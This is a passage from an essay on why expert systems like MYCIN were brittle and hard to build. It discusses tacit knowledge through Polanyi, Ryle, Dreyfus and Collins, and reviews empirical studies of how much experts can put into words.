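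The order of conditions linked by "and" makes no difference in ordinary logic, but in MYCIN it determined which questions the physician saw. The program checked the age first, so if the patient was six, it dropped the rule without asking about alcohol. If the two conditions had been reversed, it would have reached the same diagnosis, but only after asking whether a six-year-old was an alcoholic. The order therefore encoded the fact that young children are hardly ever alcoholics.

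An engineer tidying the rules could easily have swapped the conditions without realising that their order mattered. The team might well have missed the change too, because they reran old cases overnight to look for differences in the advice, and the advice would have been the same.

GUIDON's mistake about the 34-year-old came from the same ambiguity. In the rule about *Neisseria*, being between 15 and 55 is itself evidence for the organism, whereas being over 17 in Rule 535 only makes the next question sensible. The two conditions look alike in the written rules, but a teaching program has to distinguish them.

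Clancey and Letsinger also found a more general principle that was implicit in MYCIN's rules but not stated anywhere. When the laboratory has found an organism, circumstantial evidence still counts, but for less. MYCIN's developers had written 40 pairs of rules, with one rule in each pair for patients with laboratory evidence and the other for patients without it. Anyone who wanted to change the principle would have had to notice the pattern and edit every pair.

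NEOMYCIN put facts like the one about children and alcohol into separate rules, where people could read and change them. Rule 535 had applied this fact without exception, but Clancey pointed out that it is only usually true, so it ought to have a certainty factor.

### McCarthy's cholera patient

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers planned and usually do not detect their own limitations. "Brittleness" became the usual word for a system's tendency to fail badly on cases just outside those its rules were written for.

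His example was a patient with the cholera bacterium in the intestines. Given this fact, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the course ended, because the damaged intestines keep losing fluid while the antibiotic works.

The advice was sound about which drug kills the organism. MYCIN had information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It also did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the same lecture, McCarthy notes that the doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of the treatments. They assumed that someone would keep the patient alive while the drug worked, and the rules did not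 mention this.

MYCIN printed "unrecognized response" if a user entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease. But it accepted the cholera bacterium and recommended a drug, although its builders had designed it for blood infections and meningitis.

One more rule about replacing fluids would have fixed this case, but a general fix was much harder. The notations that McCarthy knew of described an event by the new situation it produced, and none could conveniently describe two processes running at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid. He considered this a major unsolved problem.

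Clancey had a similar example involving *Coccidioides*, a fungus that can cause meningitis. People normally catch it by visiting places where it lives, such as California's San Joaquin Valley. In a sample consultation that Clancey and Letsinger print, the user answers no to NEOMYCIN's question about whether the patient has ever been to such an area, and the rules that use a visit as evidence for *Coccidioides* fail. But unusual winds once carried the fungus to the San Francisco Bay Area, where people who had not been to the valley caught the disease. Anyone who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but the travel question is reliable only if the fungus stays in its usual areas.

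### When nobody checks the advice

McCarthy defended MYCIN against the cholera objection by noting that the physician will presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and will look elsewhere for how to treat it. When he asked experts whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors, some said it was, if someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near ready because it had no information about its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

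In the discussion after the lecture, printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, an audience member argued that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that with MYCIN the physician is supposed to provide the common sense. He was unsure whether MYCIN needed it too, but thought many other kinds of program would clearly be useless without it.

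His defence of MYCIN depends on the physician being there. If a hospital connected MYCIN to a machine that dispenses drugs, a cholera patient would get two weeks of tetracycline and no fluids. Rules that were adequate as advice to a physician would become dangerous, even though nobody had changed them. Whether a set of written rules is complete therefore depends partly on who will act on them and what that person already knows.

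A hospital using MYCIN without a physician would have had to replace everything the physician contributed, and nobody had a list of those contributions. Clancey and Letsinger point out that MYCIN's method worked only because the user had already decided, before the consultation, to focus on meningitis. The program could check whether the evidence fitted meningitis, but it could not have generated that hypothesis from a headache and a fever. The physician also had to decide which observations to report and, after the consultation, to treat everything about the patient that was not an infection.

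An AI agent that tidies a shared drive is more like the dispensing machine than like MYCIN, because it can delete a file before anyone has read its plan. Having a person review the plan first would help, though trained people also apply rules where they should not, as the spotted fever survey shows.

### The birdcage and the penguin

People can reasonably leave some things unsaid. In the same lecture, McCarthy imagines a customer hiring someone to build a birdcage. If the builder leaves off the top and the customer refuses to pay because the bird might fly away, a judge will side with the customer. But if the customer refuses to pay full price for a cage with a top because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, unless the customer had mentioned the penguin.

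McCarthy draws a convention from this. A customer need not say that the bird can fly, but must say that it cannot if this matters to the job. The convention keeps instructions short and makes the builder responsible for knowing what is normal for birds and the customer responsible for mentioning whatever is unusual about this one.

A speaker can therefore leave a great deal out of an instruction without having forgotten it or being unable to express it. The customer could easily have said that birds fly, but he didn't because he could rely on the builder to know. The physicians who could not explain their own rules left the same gap in the written result, but for a different reason.

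The convention works only if the listener already has the normal assumptions. MYCIN needed a separate rule for each one, such as a rule to assume that a round bacterium was gram-positive if the stain result was unknown, so the people who wrote its rules could not safely rely on the convention. McCarthy hoped to give programs the normal assumptions in a logic that allowed for exceptions, and the Cyc project later tried to write down common sense on a very large scale.

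Speakers may also fail to mention an exception because they don't realise it is one. A customer who has kept only penguins may not think to say that the bird is unusual. The doctors who wrote MYCIN's rules were used to hospitals where somebody always looks after a patient's fluids. To someone working in such a hospital, this arrangement does not look like a special circumstance that a program would need to be told about.

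### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993 Clancey had changed his mind about what the missing reasons were. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. His group had thought of knowledge as something stored in experts' heads, which engineers transferred to the program and, through it, to students. On that view, support knowledge was the part that nobody had copied.

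Clancey had once thought that the justification of a rule was an objective record of why the rule was correct, but he came to see it as an interpretation that people make afterwards to help them understand and improve what they have written. People can find any number of reasons for or against the same rule as circumstances change. He thought the most useful reasons were the problems people had found when they tried to use the previous version. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who developed ripple-down rules, reached a similar view of how experts justify their conclusions.

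An example from his earlier analysis fits the new view well. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biological research has since discredited this explanation, but the rule remains useful, so its value cannot have come from the explanation.

Clancey had also come to see drawbacks in spelling out conditions. NEOMYCIN had a general instruction to ask broad questions before narrow ones. Engineers could replace it with a rule listing the exact circumstances in which this helps, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. But the program would then have to determine whether the doctor was in a hurry and how rare the finding was, and it would stop asking broad questions in other situations where they might have been useful.

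The meaning of the written words could change too. As MYCIN grew, its developers broadened the term "significance" until it covered both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. In his earlier work, Clancey wanted better-designed notation to prevent such shifts. By 1993 he thought they happened whenever people extended a body of written knowledge, and that no notation could rule them out.

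The revision came from reflection on years of work rather than a new experiment, and it fits some omissions better than others. Whoever put age before alcoholism in Rule 535 presumably knew why and could have added a note. An engineer could have looked up the effect of tetracycline on teeth, which was established medicine. For knowledge of this kind, the old picture of a store that nobody had fully copied is roughly right. But an interview was unlikely to reveal that wind could carry a fungus to the Bay Area, because nobody had a reason to think about it until it happened.

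If the expert already knows all the reasons behind a rule, engineers should eventually be able to collect them by asking enough questions. But they cannot collect them all in advance if people work out some of the reasons only when a new case comes up. A written reason still helps the next person judge whether the rule fits a case its author never considered, though that person may have to correct the reason as well as the rule.

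Clancey said that if he had had this outlook in 1975, he would have taken MYCIN to the medical school before building GUIDON and shown the students cases it handled well. Then he would have challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed, and to explain why.

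## Does tacit knowledge explain the bottleneck?

People often cite Michael Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell to explain why experts have difficulty stating what they know. According to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester until 1948 and then professor of social sciences there for ten years. Much of his account, set out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), concerns how scientists make discoveries, and he did not have computers in mind. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he recalls starting from the conviction that no rules can account for the way a researcher finds a good idea. Whether his account also fits physicians who could not list their rules depends on which part of it we use.

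### Attending from one thing to another

A person feeling their way in the dark with a stick at first notices it jerking against their palm. With practice, they stop noticing the jerks and feel the tip of the stick touching a wall or a step. Polanyi describes this as attending from the jerks to the wall. The person has focal awareness of the wall but only subsidiary awareness of the sensations in their hand, although those sensations supply all the information.

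Polanyi thought that we recognise faces in this way too. We can pick out a friend among a million people, relying on the eyes, lips and chin without attending to any of them, and usually we cannot say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes a file of 550 slides of facial features that the British police used. A witness chose the closest eyes, lips and chin, and the police assembled a likeness from them, but it was still only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of Gold, a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

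Polanyi's medical examples are closer to MYCIN. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he thought the lists were useless to students until they had learned to apply them at the bedside. Medical students also struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray.

He added that people cannot attend to the details of a skill and perform it smoothly at the same time. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to go on playing. If this holds for diagnosis, asking a physician to describe each step while examining a patient could disturb the diagnosis. The disturbance need not last, because the pianist can turn his attention back to the music. Polanyi also accepted that analyzing a skill can improve it once the performer has put the parts back together.

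### A weak claim and a strong one

Polanyi made two claims that have different consequences for expert systems. The weak claim is that people know things they have not stated, and often could not state if asked. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers into a curve on that side, and according to Polanyi the radius of the curve is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing this formula, and memorising it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

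Polanyi argued that researchers do not contradict him when they study a skilled person's movements and describe many of them, because the person had the skill before the study and could not describe it then. The weak claim is therefore about what someone can tell at a particular time, and a knowledge engineer might still get the rule out of him a week later. The claim is true of the MYCIN physicians, but we cannot learn from it whether their knowledge was hard to put into words or whether they had simply never tried.

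The strong claim is that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. Polanyi wrote that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable." He imagines somebody who has never seen a car learning a driving manual by heart. The learner must still match the words and pictures to the pedals and levers, and then practise until he no longer needs the text. *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) uses Polanyi's example of a map to explain the same point. However detailed the map is, the traveller has to work out where he is on it. Somebody could write instructions for that, but he would have to understand and apply those too.

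Engineers can add rules to the knowledge base to fill the gaps that the weak claim describes. If the strong claim is right, something outside the knowledge base must still connect the rules to the world, no matter how many rules engineers add.

### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had already given an argument for something close to the strong claim. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacks the view that acting intelligently always means first considering a rule and then carrying it out. He points out that people make good jokes and behave tactfully without being able to state any rules for doing so. People also reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. His main objection is that the view leads to an infinite regress:

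1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires the person to consider a suitable rule first.
2. Considering rules is itself something people do well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer could call to mind a cooking recipe.
3. To choose a suitable rule intelligently, he would therefore first have to consider another rule, about which rules to consider.
4. The same applies to that rule, and so on, so he could never begin.

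Someone who has the right rule in mind still has to apply it. A rule cannot mention every detail of a situation, so a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by accepting the principles of the military theorist Clausewitz.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports an objection from Carl Ginet, who observed that people leaving a room turn the knob and push without putting into words the fact that this opens the door. They use their knowledge of that fact without having to consider it first, so the regress never starts. On this view, Ryle refuted only the idea that we must rehearse rules before acting. Julia Tanney defends Ryle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She argues that if rules operate in us unconsciously, we still can't explain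 why the right one operates at the right time.

We can inspect MYCIN to see what stopped the regress. Its inference engine applied each rule without consulting another rule to find out how. If the engine could not already apply rules, adding a rule to accept the THEN part whenever the IF part holds would not have helped, because the engine could not have applied that rule either. Ryle used a similar example, adapted from Lewis Carroll, of a student who understands the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. Giving the student the further premise that it does follow doesn't help.

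Ryle was right that something other than a written rule must apply the rules, but this caused no trouble for MYCIN, whose inference engine applied them. The engine could not, however, look at a patient and decide whether the words in a rule fitted. The physician had to judge, for example, whether the patient's drinking amounted to alcoholism before typing an answer. The regress argument explains why a knowledge base always needs this kind of help. It does not explain why filling the knowledge base took so long, since an expert might be able to state every rule he uses and still need judgement to apply them.

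### Do experts follow rules at all?

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, and his brother Stuart gave a more direct explanation of the bottleneck. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, an essay first published in 1984 and revised in about 1997, they argue that people rely on rules mainly while they are learning. They describe five stages of learning, using a driver as an example.

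| Stage | How the driver decides |
|---|---|
| Novice | Follows a rule about something anyone can read off: change to second gear when the speedometer shows ten miles an hour. |
| Advanced beginner | Follows a rule about something learned from examples: change up when the engine sounds as if it is racing. |
| Competent | Chooses a goal and works out what matters for it. Leaving a freeway, considers the speed, the road surface and the hurry, and decides whether to slow down. |
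| Proficient | Feels at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake or ease off. |
| Expert | Slows down by the right amount without deciding to. |

According to the brothers, an expert has learned to distinguish thousands of kinds of situation and responds to each directly. When asked for rules, he can only go back to those he learned as a beginner and no longer uses. A program built from those rules will outdo a human beginner, because it is fast and forgets nothing, but it will be "at best competent". The brothers compare knowledge engineers to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for a rule for recognising piety and got examples instead.

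Their evidence includes an experiment by Stuart Dreyfus with the chess master Julio Kaplan. Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him at about one a second. He more than held his own over a series of games. This suggests that he was not consciously reasoning his way to each move, but he could still have been following rules unconsciously.

Feigenbaum believed that experts have rules of that sort. In a passage the brothers quote, he says that we once had to think hard about the steps of tying a shoe, but after we have tied many shoes the knowledge is "compiled". Compiling a program translates it from text people can read into instructions a machine can run quickly. On this account, the expert still uses the rules, and the engineer's job is to recover them in readable form.

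The record of expert systems counts against some of the Dreyfus brothers' claims. If experts could offer only beginners' rules, the rules engineers collected should have looked like those in textbooks, but no textbook contained PUFF's 55 rules on lung disease. McDermott got many of R1's rules by showing experts the program's mistakes, which drew out special cases that a beginner would not have known. The brothers also wrote that no program could rival the experts who supplied its knowledge, but DENDRAL usually did better than the experts on the molecular families it covered.

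Feigenbaum's account has difficulties too. It fits tying shoelaces, and perhaps the tetracycline rule, where a doctor may once have learned the reason and then stopped needing it. But nobody learns to recognise faces by following steps, so there is nothing to compile. Feigenbaum reported that when he offered experts a rule they seemed to be using, they would agree and then add that it stops being true once you have seen enough patients or chip designs. He complained that this threatened to reduce knowledge to "ten thousand special cases". The Dreyfus brothers took that as a fair description of what an expert knows.

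The engineers needed only rules that led to the same conclusions as the expert, although both sides assumed that the success of expert systems depended on what was in the expert's head. Polanyi's formula describes what cyclists do without their consulting it, and an engineer could use a formula of that kind to make a machine balance. Similarly, a lung specialist may recognise a disease at a glance, and 55 rules may still reproduce most of his diagnoses. So even if the Dreyfus brothers are right that experts follow no rules, rules might still match the experts' results.

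Whether a manageable number of rules is enough depends on the subject. PUFF had few diagnoses to choose from and worked from a standard test. Arthur Samuel, who began writing a checkers program in 1947, collected rules of thumb from masters for decades. By his own account, the program could beat any amateur but not a champion. Programs have since overtaken the best human players at checkers and chess, mainly by searching far more positions and, later, by learning from play. The Dreyfus brothers also predicted that by the end of the century researchers would give up trying to build general intelligence from hand-written rules. They were broadly right, as language models learn from text instead.

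### Collins's three kinds

The word "tacit" has been used for a cyclist's balance, a physician's unstated reasons and the recognition of a face, and some philosophers doubt that these belong in one category. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to think that all his cases share one pattern. *The explicit dimension*, a critique of how management researchers use the concept, objects that "tacit" and "unconscious" do not mean the same thing. Polanyi himself had separated the two, noting that a skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling his body but could not say by what principles he keeps his balance.

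In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes his complaint that Polanyi had made the subject seem more mysterious than it is. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. According to Commoncog, a site about expertise, they leave it unsaid because they do not know how to put it or do not want to. Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what our bodies can do. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals have it by taking part in that society. Riding a bicycle involves both somatic and collective knowledge, since balance is somatic while getting through traffic depends on knowing how other people behave on the road.

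The table below applies Collins's division to the question of writing knowledge down. The answers in the last two columns are inferences from the cases, and he might not accept all of them.

| Kind | Example | Who could write it down? | For what reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Staff at Digital's plant began assembling orders before all the parts were known | Anyone who knows it, once somebody asks | A person or a program, provided the writer supplies whatever else that reader lacks |
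| Somatic | Keeping a bicycle upright | A scientist who studies the skill, more often than the person who has it | The builder of a machine. A human learner still has to practise. |
| Collective | Getting through traffic, or a formal dinner | People in the society can write down parts of it, but probably nobody can write all of it | Mainly someone who already knows how people in that society behave |

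Most of the omissions from expert systems were relational, including how the plant handled incomplete orders, why Rule 535 put age before alcoholism, and the need for fluids in McCarthy's cholera case. Many physicians could not explain a rule they followed, but someone else often could, so someone other than the expert can write down the missing knowledge.

Calling this knowledge "relational" may make these omissions sound easier to avoid than they were. A doctor could have stated any one of these medical facts, but to state all such facts he would have had to notice that each was missing. The engineer could not easily have helped by asking, because knowing to ask about fluids would have required knowing most of the answer already.

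Somatic knowledge had little to do with the bottleneck, because the programs left the seeing and touching to people. MYCIN needed the result of a Gram stain, but someone in the laboratory prepared the slide and looked through the microscope, and the physician typed in the answer. A program that had to examine the slide itself would have run into the difficulty that Polanyi described. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, computers became good at recognising faces and voices only when they could learn from large numbers of labelled examples, because people had no explicit account of how they do it.

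*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins confuses a process in the world with a person's knowledge of that process. A physicist who describes how a bicycle stays up has not put the cyclist's knowledge into words. The objection may well be right, but it matters less to an engineer, who needs a description that works in a machine, than to someone teaching people to ride.

Collective knowledge is harder to find in the old programs because so little of it was included. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber (2013) reports that Collins thinks of individuals as parasites on collective knowledge. In *Tacit knowledge*, UnderstandingSociety (2009) asks what people must know to get through a formal dinner or a heated argument in a union hall. An etiquette book can help with the dinner, but manners change, and the guest still has to see when a joke would offend.

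Doctors rely on this kind of knowledge when they weigh stained teeth against the danger of an infection. MYCIN's developers relied on it too when they gradually broadened the meaning of "significance" and still understood one another. That episode fits Allen's (2019) argument in *The Tacit Dimensions of Normative Rules* that people depend on tacit knowledge when they make and change rules as well as when they apply them.

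The lack of collective knowledge explains brittleness better than it explains slow progress. Engineers could build a useful program without collective knowledge as long as its users supplied that knowledge. *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of a later book by Hubert Dreyfus, criticises him for overlooking how much users contribute to what computers seem able to do. MYCIN, for example, did not need to detect when a rule had stopped making sense, because the physician using it could do so.

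Tacit knowledge therefore explains part of the bottleneck, mostly through relational tacit knowledge, which Collins considers the least mysterious kind. It explains why engineers had to work through cases and mistakes instead of asking for a list. But much of the effort on R1 went into dealing with changing products, awkward notation and incorrect parts data, which have nothing to do with tacit knowledge.

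### Which kind are background constraints?

Background constraints are rarely somatic, meaning that they rarely depend on bodily skill. An agent tidying a shared drive needs no sense of balance. People designed the drive, its folders and the office routines that depend on them. The column in *Communications of the ACM* argues that people can often explain what they designed themselves, and that AI systems should accept such explanations when offered. It compares a system that learns only from examples to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's procedures and prefers to work them out by watching.

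Individually, most of these constraints are relational. Once the question comes up, anyone can say that the agent must not delete the only copy of a file. Sometimes the person giving the instruction lacks knowledge that a colleague has. The manager may not know that a monthly report looks up a spreadsheet by its name, but the person who built the report could say so in a sentence.

Recognising when a constraint applies, and when someone should break it, usually takes collective knowledge. A folder of notes from staff appraisals may not be labelled private, but most people who have worked in an office would know not to share it with the whole company. They would also know that the owner of the notes can ask for a copy to go to a new manager. A manager can write "keep private folders private" in four words, but the agent still has to work out which folders are private.

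## How much of what they know can people put into words?

The builders of expert systems mostly reported what they remembered from their own projects. Other researchers have run tests that compared what people said about their knowledge with what they did.

### Two sets of rules for soybean diseases

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky, at the University of Illinois, compared two ways of building a program to diagnose soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from a plant pathologist's account of how to recognise each disease. A program worked out the other set from cases pathologists had already diagnosed, a method called rule induction. The study covered 15 diseases and used 290 cases to induce the rules and 340 others to test them, according to notes by Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham that Bloedorn (1992) passed on to other researchers in *Soybean data explanation*.

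Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give these results for 340 cases:

| Result | Rules the pathologists stated | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

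The induced rules were clearly better at ranking the diseases. But the stated rules nearly always included the right disease in a list of about three, so the pathologists had managed to say a good deal about each disease.

Part of the gap may come from how the engineers turned the pathologists' words into scores. Michalski and colleagues write that if any important symptom of downy mildew is missing, such as mildew on the underside of the leaf, the disease is probably something else. In their worked example the mildew is on the upper side, yet the rule for downy mildew still scores 0.79 out of 1, because the scoring gives that symptom much less weight than the written description does. Six of the rule's seven main conditions hold, so the program gives them an average of 0.86. It multiplies this by 0.8, the weight for main conditions, and adds 0.1 for a confirming symptom. Any score above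 0.65 counts as a possible diagnosis, so the program lists downy mildew as an alternative to powdery mildew, which scores 0.9.

The engineers tried several ways of combining the conditions and kept the one that worked best for each set of rules, but they assumed the weights of 0.8 for main conditions and 0.2 for confirming ones.

The induced rules also had an advantage because they came from the same collection of cases as the test. The program could pick up anything that happened to hold in that collection, while the pathologist was describing the diseases in general. Edwards found that the two rules for Phyllosticta leaf spot contradicted each other. The pathologist's rule required normal or high rainfall, and the induced rule required normal or low. The ten cases in her copy of the data agreed with the induced rule, but 17 cases in another file from Michalski agreed with the pathologist's,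 and she could not determine which was right. Her copy differed from the original data, and she could not reproduce the published results from it, even for simple rules.

One half of the induced rule for purple seed stain requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no mention of purple. That was presumably enough to separate the disease from the others in the collection, but it would be an odd way to describe the disease to a farmer, and it might well fail on a plant with some other problem.

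Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, argues that an induced rule may account for an expert's decisions without being the rule the expert uses, and that an expert who finds it plausible may be mistaken. Bloomfield also asks why we should trust experts to choose good examples and the right features to record if they cannot fully explain what they do. Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, reply that experts' ability to do this is "a regular empirical finding" and cite the soybean work. They add that missing features harm rules written by hand just as much.

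The figures they cite are different because they come from a 1976 report on the same project. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) describes that version in more detail, with 19 diseases and 376 test cases. The rules stated by the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were right in 83% of cases, and the induced rules in more than 99%. Jacobsen then worked hard to improve his rules and reached 93%. If these figures are correct, he closed more than half of the gap between his rules and the induced ones once he knew his were falling short. He later adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material, which he could do only because he could read and understand them.

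The pathologists also supplied much of what the induction program needed, including diagnoses of the example cases. People had selected the features the program used to describe each plant, such as leaf spots and seed colour. Michie observed that experts have no trouble saying which measurements matter, though they often include some unnecessary ones. They do worse at saying how to combine the measurements. MYCIN's experts had similar difficulty choosing a certainty factor for one rule in isolation.

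*Classification Accuracy* (Ben-David and Mandel, 1995) also found that learned models can classify cases more accurately than rules acquired explicitly from people. But practitioners disagreed about how inarticulate experts are. Michie reported, without giving figures, that tests at his Edinburgh laboratory had been conclusive, and that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can state. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, d'Agapeyeff wrote that he could not understand why anyone thought experts inarticulate. His company had persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing rules for diagnosing four routine conditions, and they agreed on drafts that were far from complete. Both men had a commercial interest in the question. Michie was a director of the company behind Expert-Ease, a rule induction package, and d'Agapeyeff's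 company sold software for writing down experts' rules.

### The reasons people give afterwards

A pathologist who states a rule is partly reporting on his own thinking, and in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that such reports are often wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* describes a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all said no when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect.

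Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. In several studies, they described the situation to people who had not taken part and asked what would influence somebody in it. The guesses resembled the participants' explanations of their own behaviour. If that is generally true, an expert's account of his reasoning may reflect what he learned about the subject more than what he does.

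The stockings are an extreme case, since the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair. They also could not have answered the question by careful introspection, because each had made only one choice. The researchers knew about the effect of position because they had counted the choices of many people.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time. Somebody who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 can report the intermediate results as they come up. If a researcher later asks why they did it that way, they may have forgotten and guess. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended having people think aloud during a task, without asking them to explain or justify anything.

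In 2011 Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke during a task and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on how well people did. Asking them to describe or explain their thoughts did change their performance, usually for the better, so an engineer who keeps asking an expert "why?" may be recording a different way of solving the problem from the one the expert normally uses.

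A reliable report can leave out most of what a person knows. Ericsson and Simon accepted that when a skill becomes automatic, people no longer attend to its intermediate steps and so cannot report them. A physician who goes straight from a child's age to the choice of drug could think aloud honestly without mentioning that some drugs stain children's teeth.

### Running a sugar factory

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, psychologists at Oxford, tested whether people can learn to do something well without learning to describe it. In one task, participants tried to keep the output of a simulated sugar factory at a target level. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and the computer displayed the resulting output, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons.

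Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation that ran the factory:

P(new) = 2 × W − P(last)

P is output in thousands of tons and W is the workforce in hundreds. If the factory has just produced 5,000 tons and the participant employs 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns the computer also moved the result up or down by 1,000 tons, which made the pattern harder to spot.

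Berry and Broadbent (1984) report three experiments with tasks of this kind in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk while they worked. Talking alone affected neither their control nor their answers, which is in line with what Fox and his colleagues found across many other tasks.

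People who controlled the factory better tended to do worse on the questions. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two kinds of learning that work against each other, one of which produces skill that people cannot put into words.

Buchner and colleagues, including Berry herself, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons. A participant who reaches it and keeps employing 900 workers will go on getting about 9,000 tons, since 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. Such a participant scores well but sees little of how the factory behaves at other output levels. The questions covered the whole range of outputs. One was what would happen if output was 6,000 tons and the next workforce was 900. The answer is 12,000 tons, and someone who had often missed the target was more likely to have seen this happen.

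They tested this with 38 students at the University of Bonn, who each had two blocks of 30 turns. The average student saw only about 20 different changes of state in each block, while the factory has 144 combinations of output and workforce. As predicted, students who controlled the factory better saw fewer different changes, and students who saw more of them answered more questions correctly. A second experiment gave similar support, but in both experiments the effect depended on conditions. For instance, a student who worked out the equation would do well at both controlling the factory and answering the questions.

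The students averaged only 5 correct answers out of 12, and random guessing would have given about 3, because the researchers also accepted answers that were one step off. So the students could say little about the factory, but the questions only asked them to predict its output, not to say what they would do next. They would have earned no marks for useful advice to a successor, such as "Employ 900 workers and leave it alone."

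Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed this research and found little evidence that skill and reportable knowledge are as separate as psychologists had supposed. Dienes and Berry (1997), however, maintained that people can learn to control such systems without being able to describe freely how to make the decisions. The two conclusions are compatible, because people may reveal knowledge when asked a well-chosen question that they would not mention if simply asked to explain the task.

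### What surgeons leave out when they teach

A laboratory game lasts an hour or so, and its players are not experts. For a 2014 paper in *Academic Medicine*, Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California filmed three expert surgeons teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens a hole in the front of the neck so that a patient can breathe. They compared transcripts of the lessons with a list of 46 steps.

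| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share the surgeons left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge, such as when the operation is needed | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The researchers also interviewed the surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a method in which the interviewer goes through a procedure and asks about each action, decision and reason. On average, the surgeons described 44% of the steps before any prompting and 66% with prompting.

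The researchers had compiled the list from interviews with these three surgeons and three others, so at least one surgeon had put each step into words. The surgeons left out most of the steps while teaching, even though every step could be stated. Even after prompting, the average surgeon had still left out a third of what the group had said.

The percentages are rough because they come from only three teachers. A combined list also tends to exaggerate omissions, because it counts a step as omitted even if only a colleague of the surgeon considers it necessary. A transcript misses whatever the surgeons showed with their hands. The omitted decisions are a greater concern, because the surgeons left out almost three-quarters of them and students cannot see a decision by watching.

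### Guidance from tutors' conversations

If experts leave out so much when they explain their work, it may be better to examine the work itself. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing collection of online tutoring conversations with first to fifth graders. Each conversation ended in a mistake by the child, and the collection included one reply to it from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The researchers who built the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors and summarised the tutors' approach in three steps.

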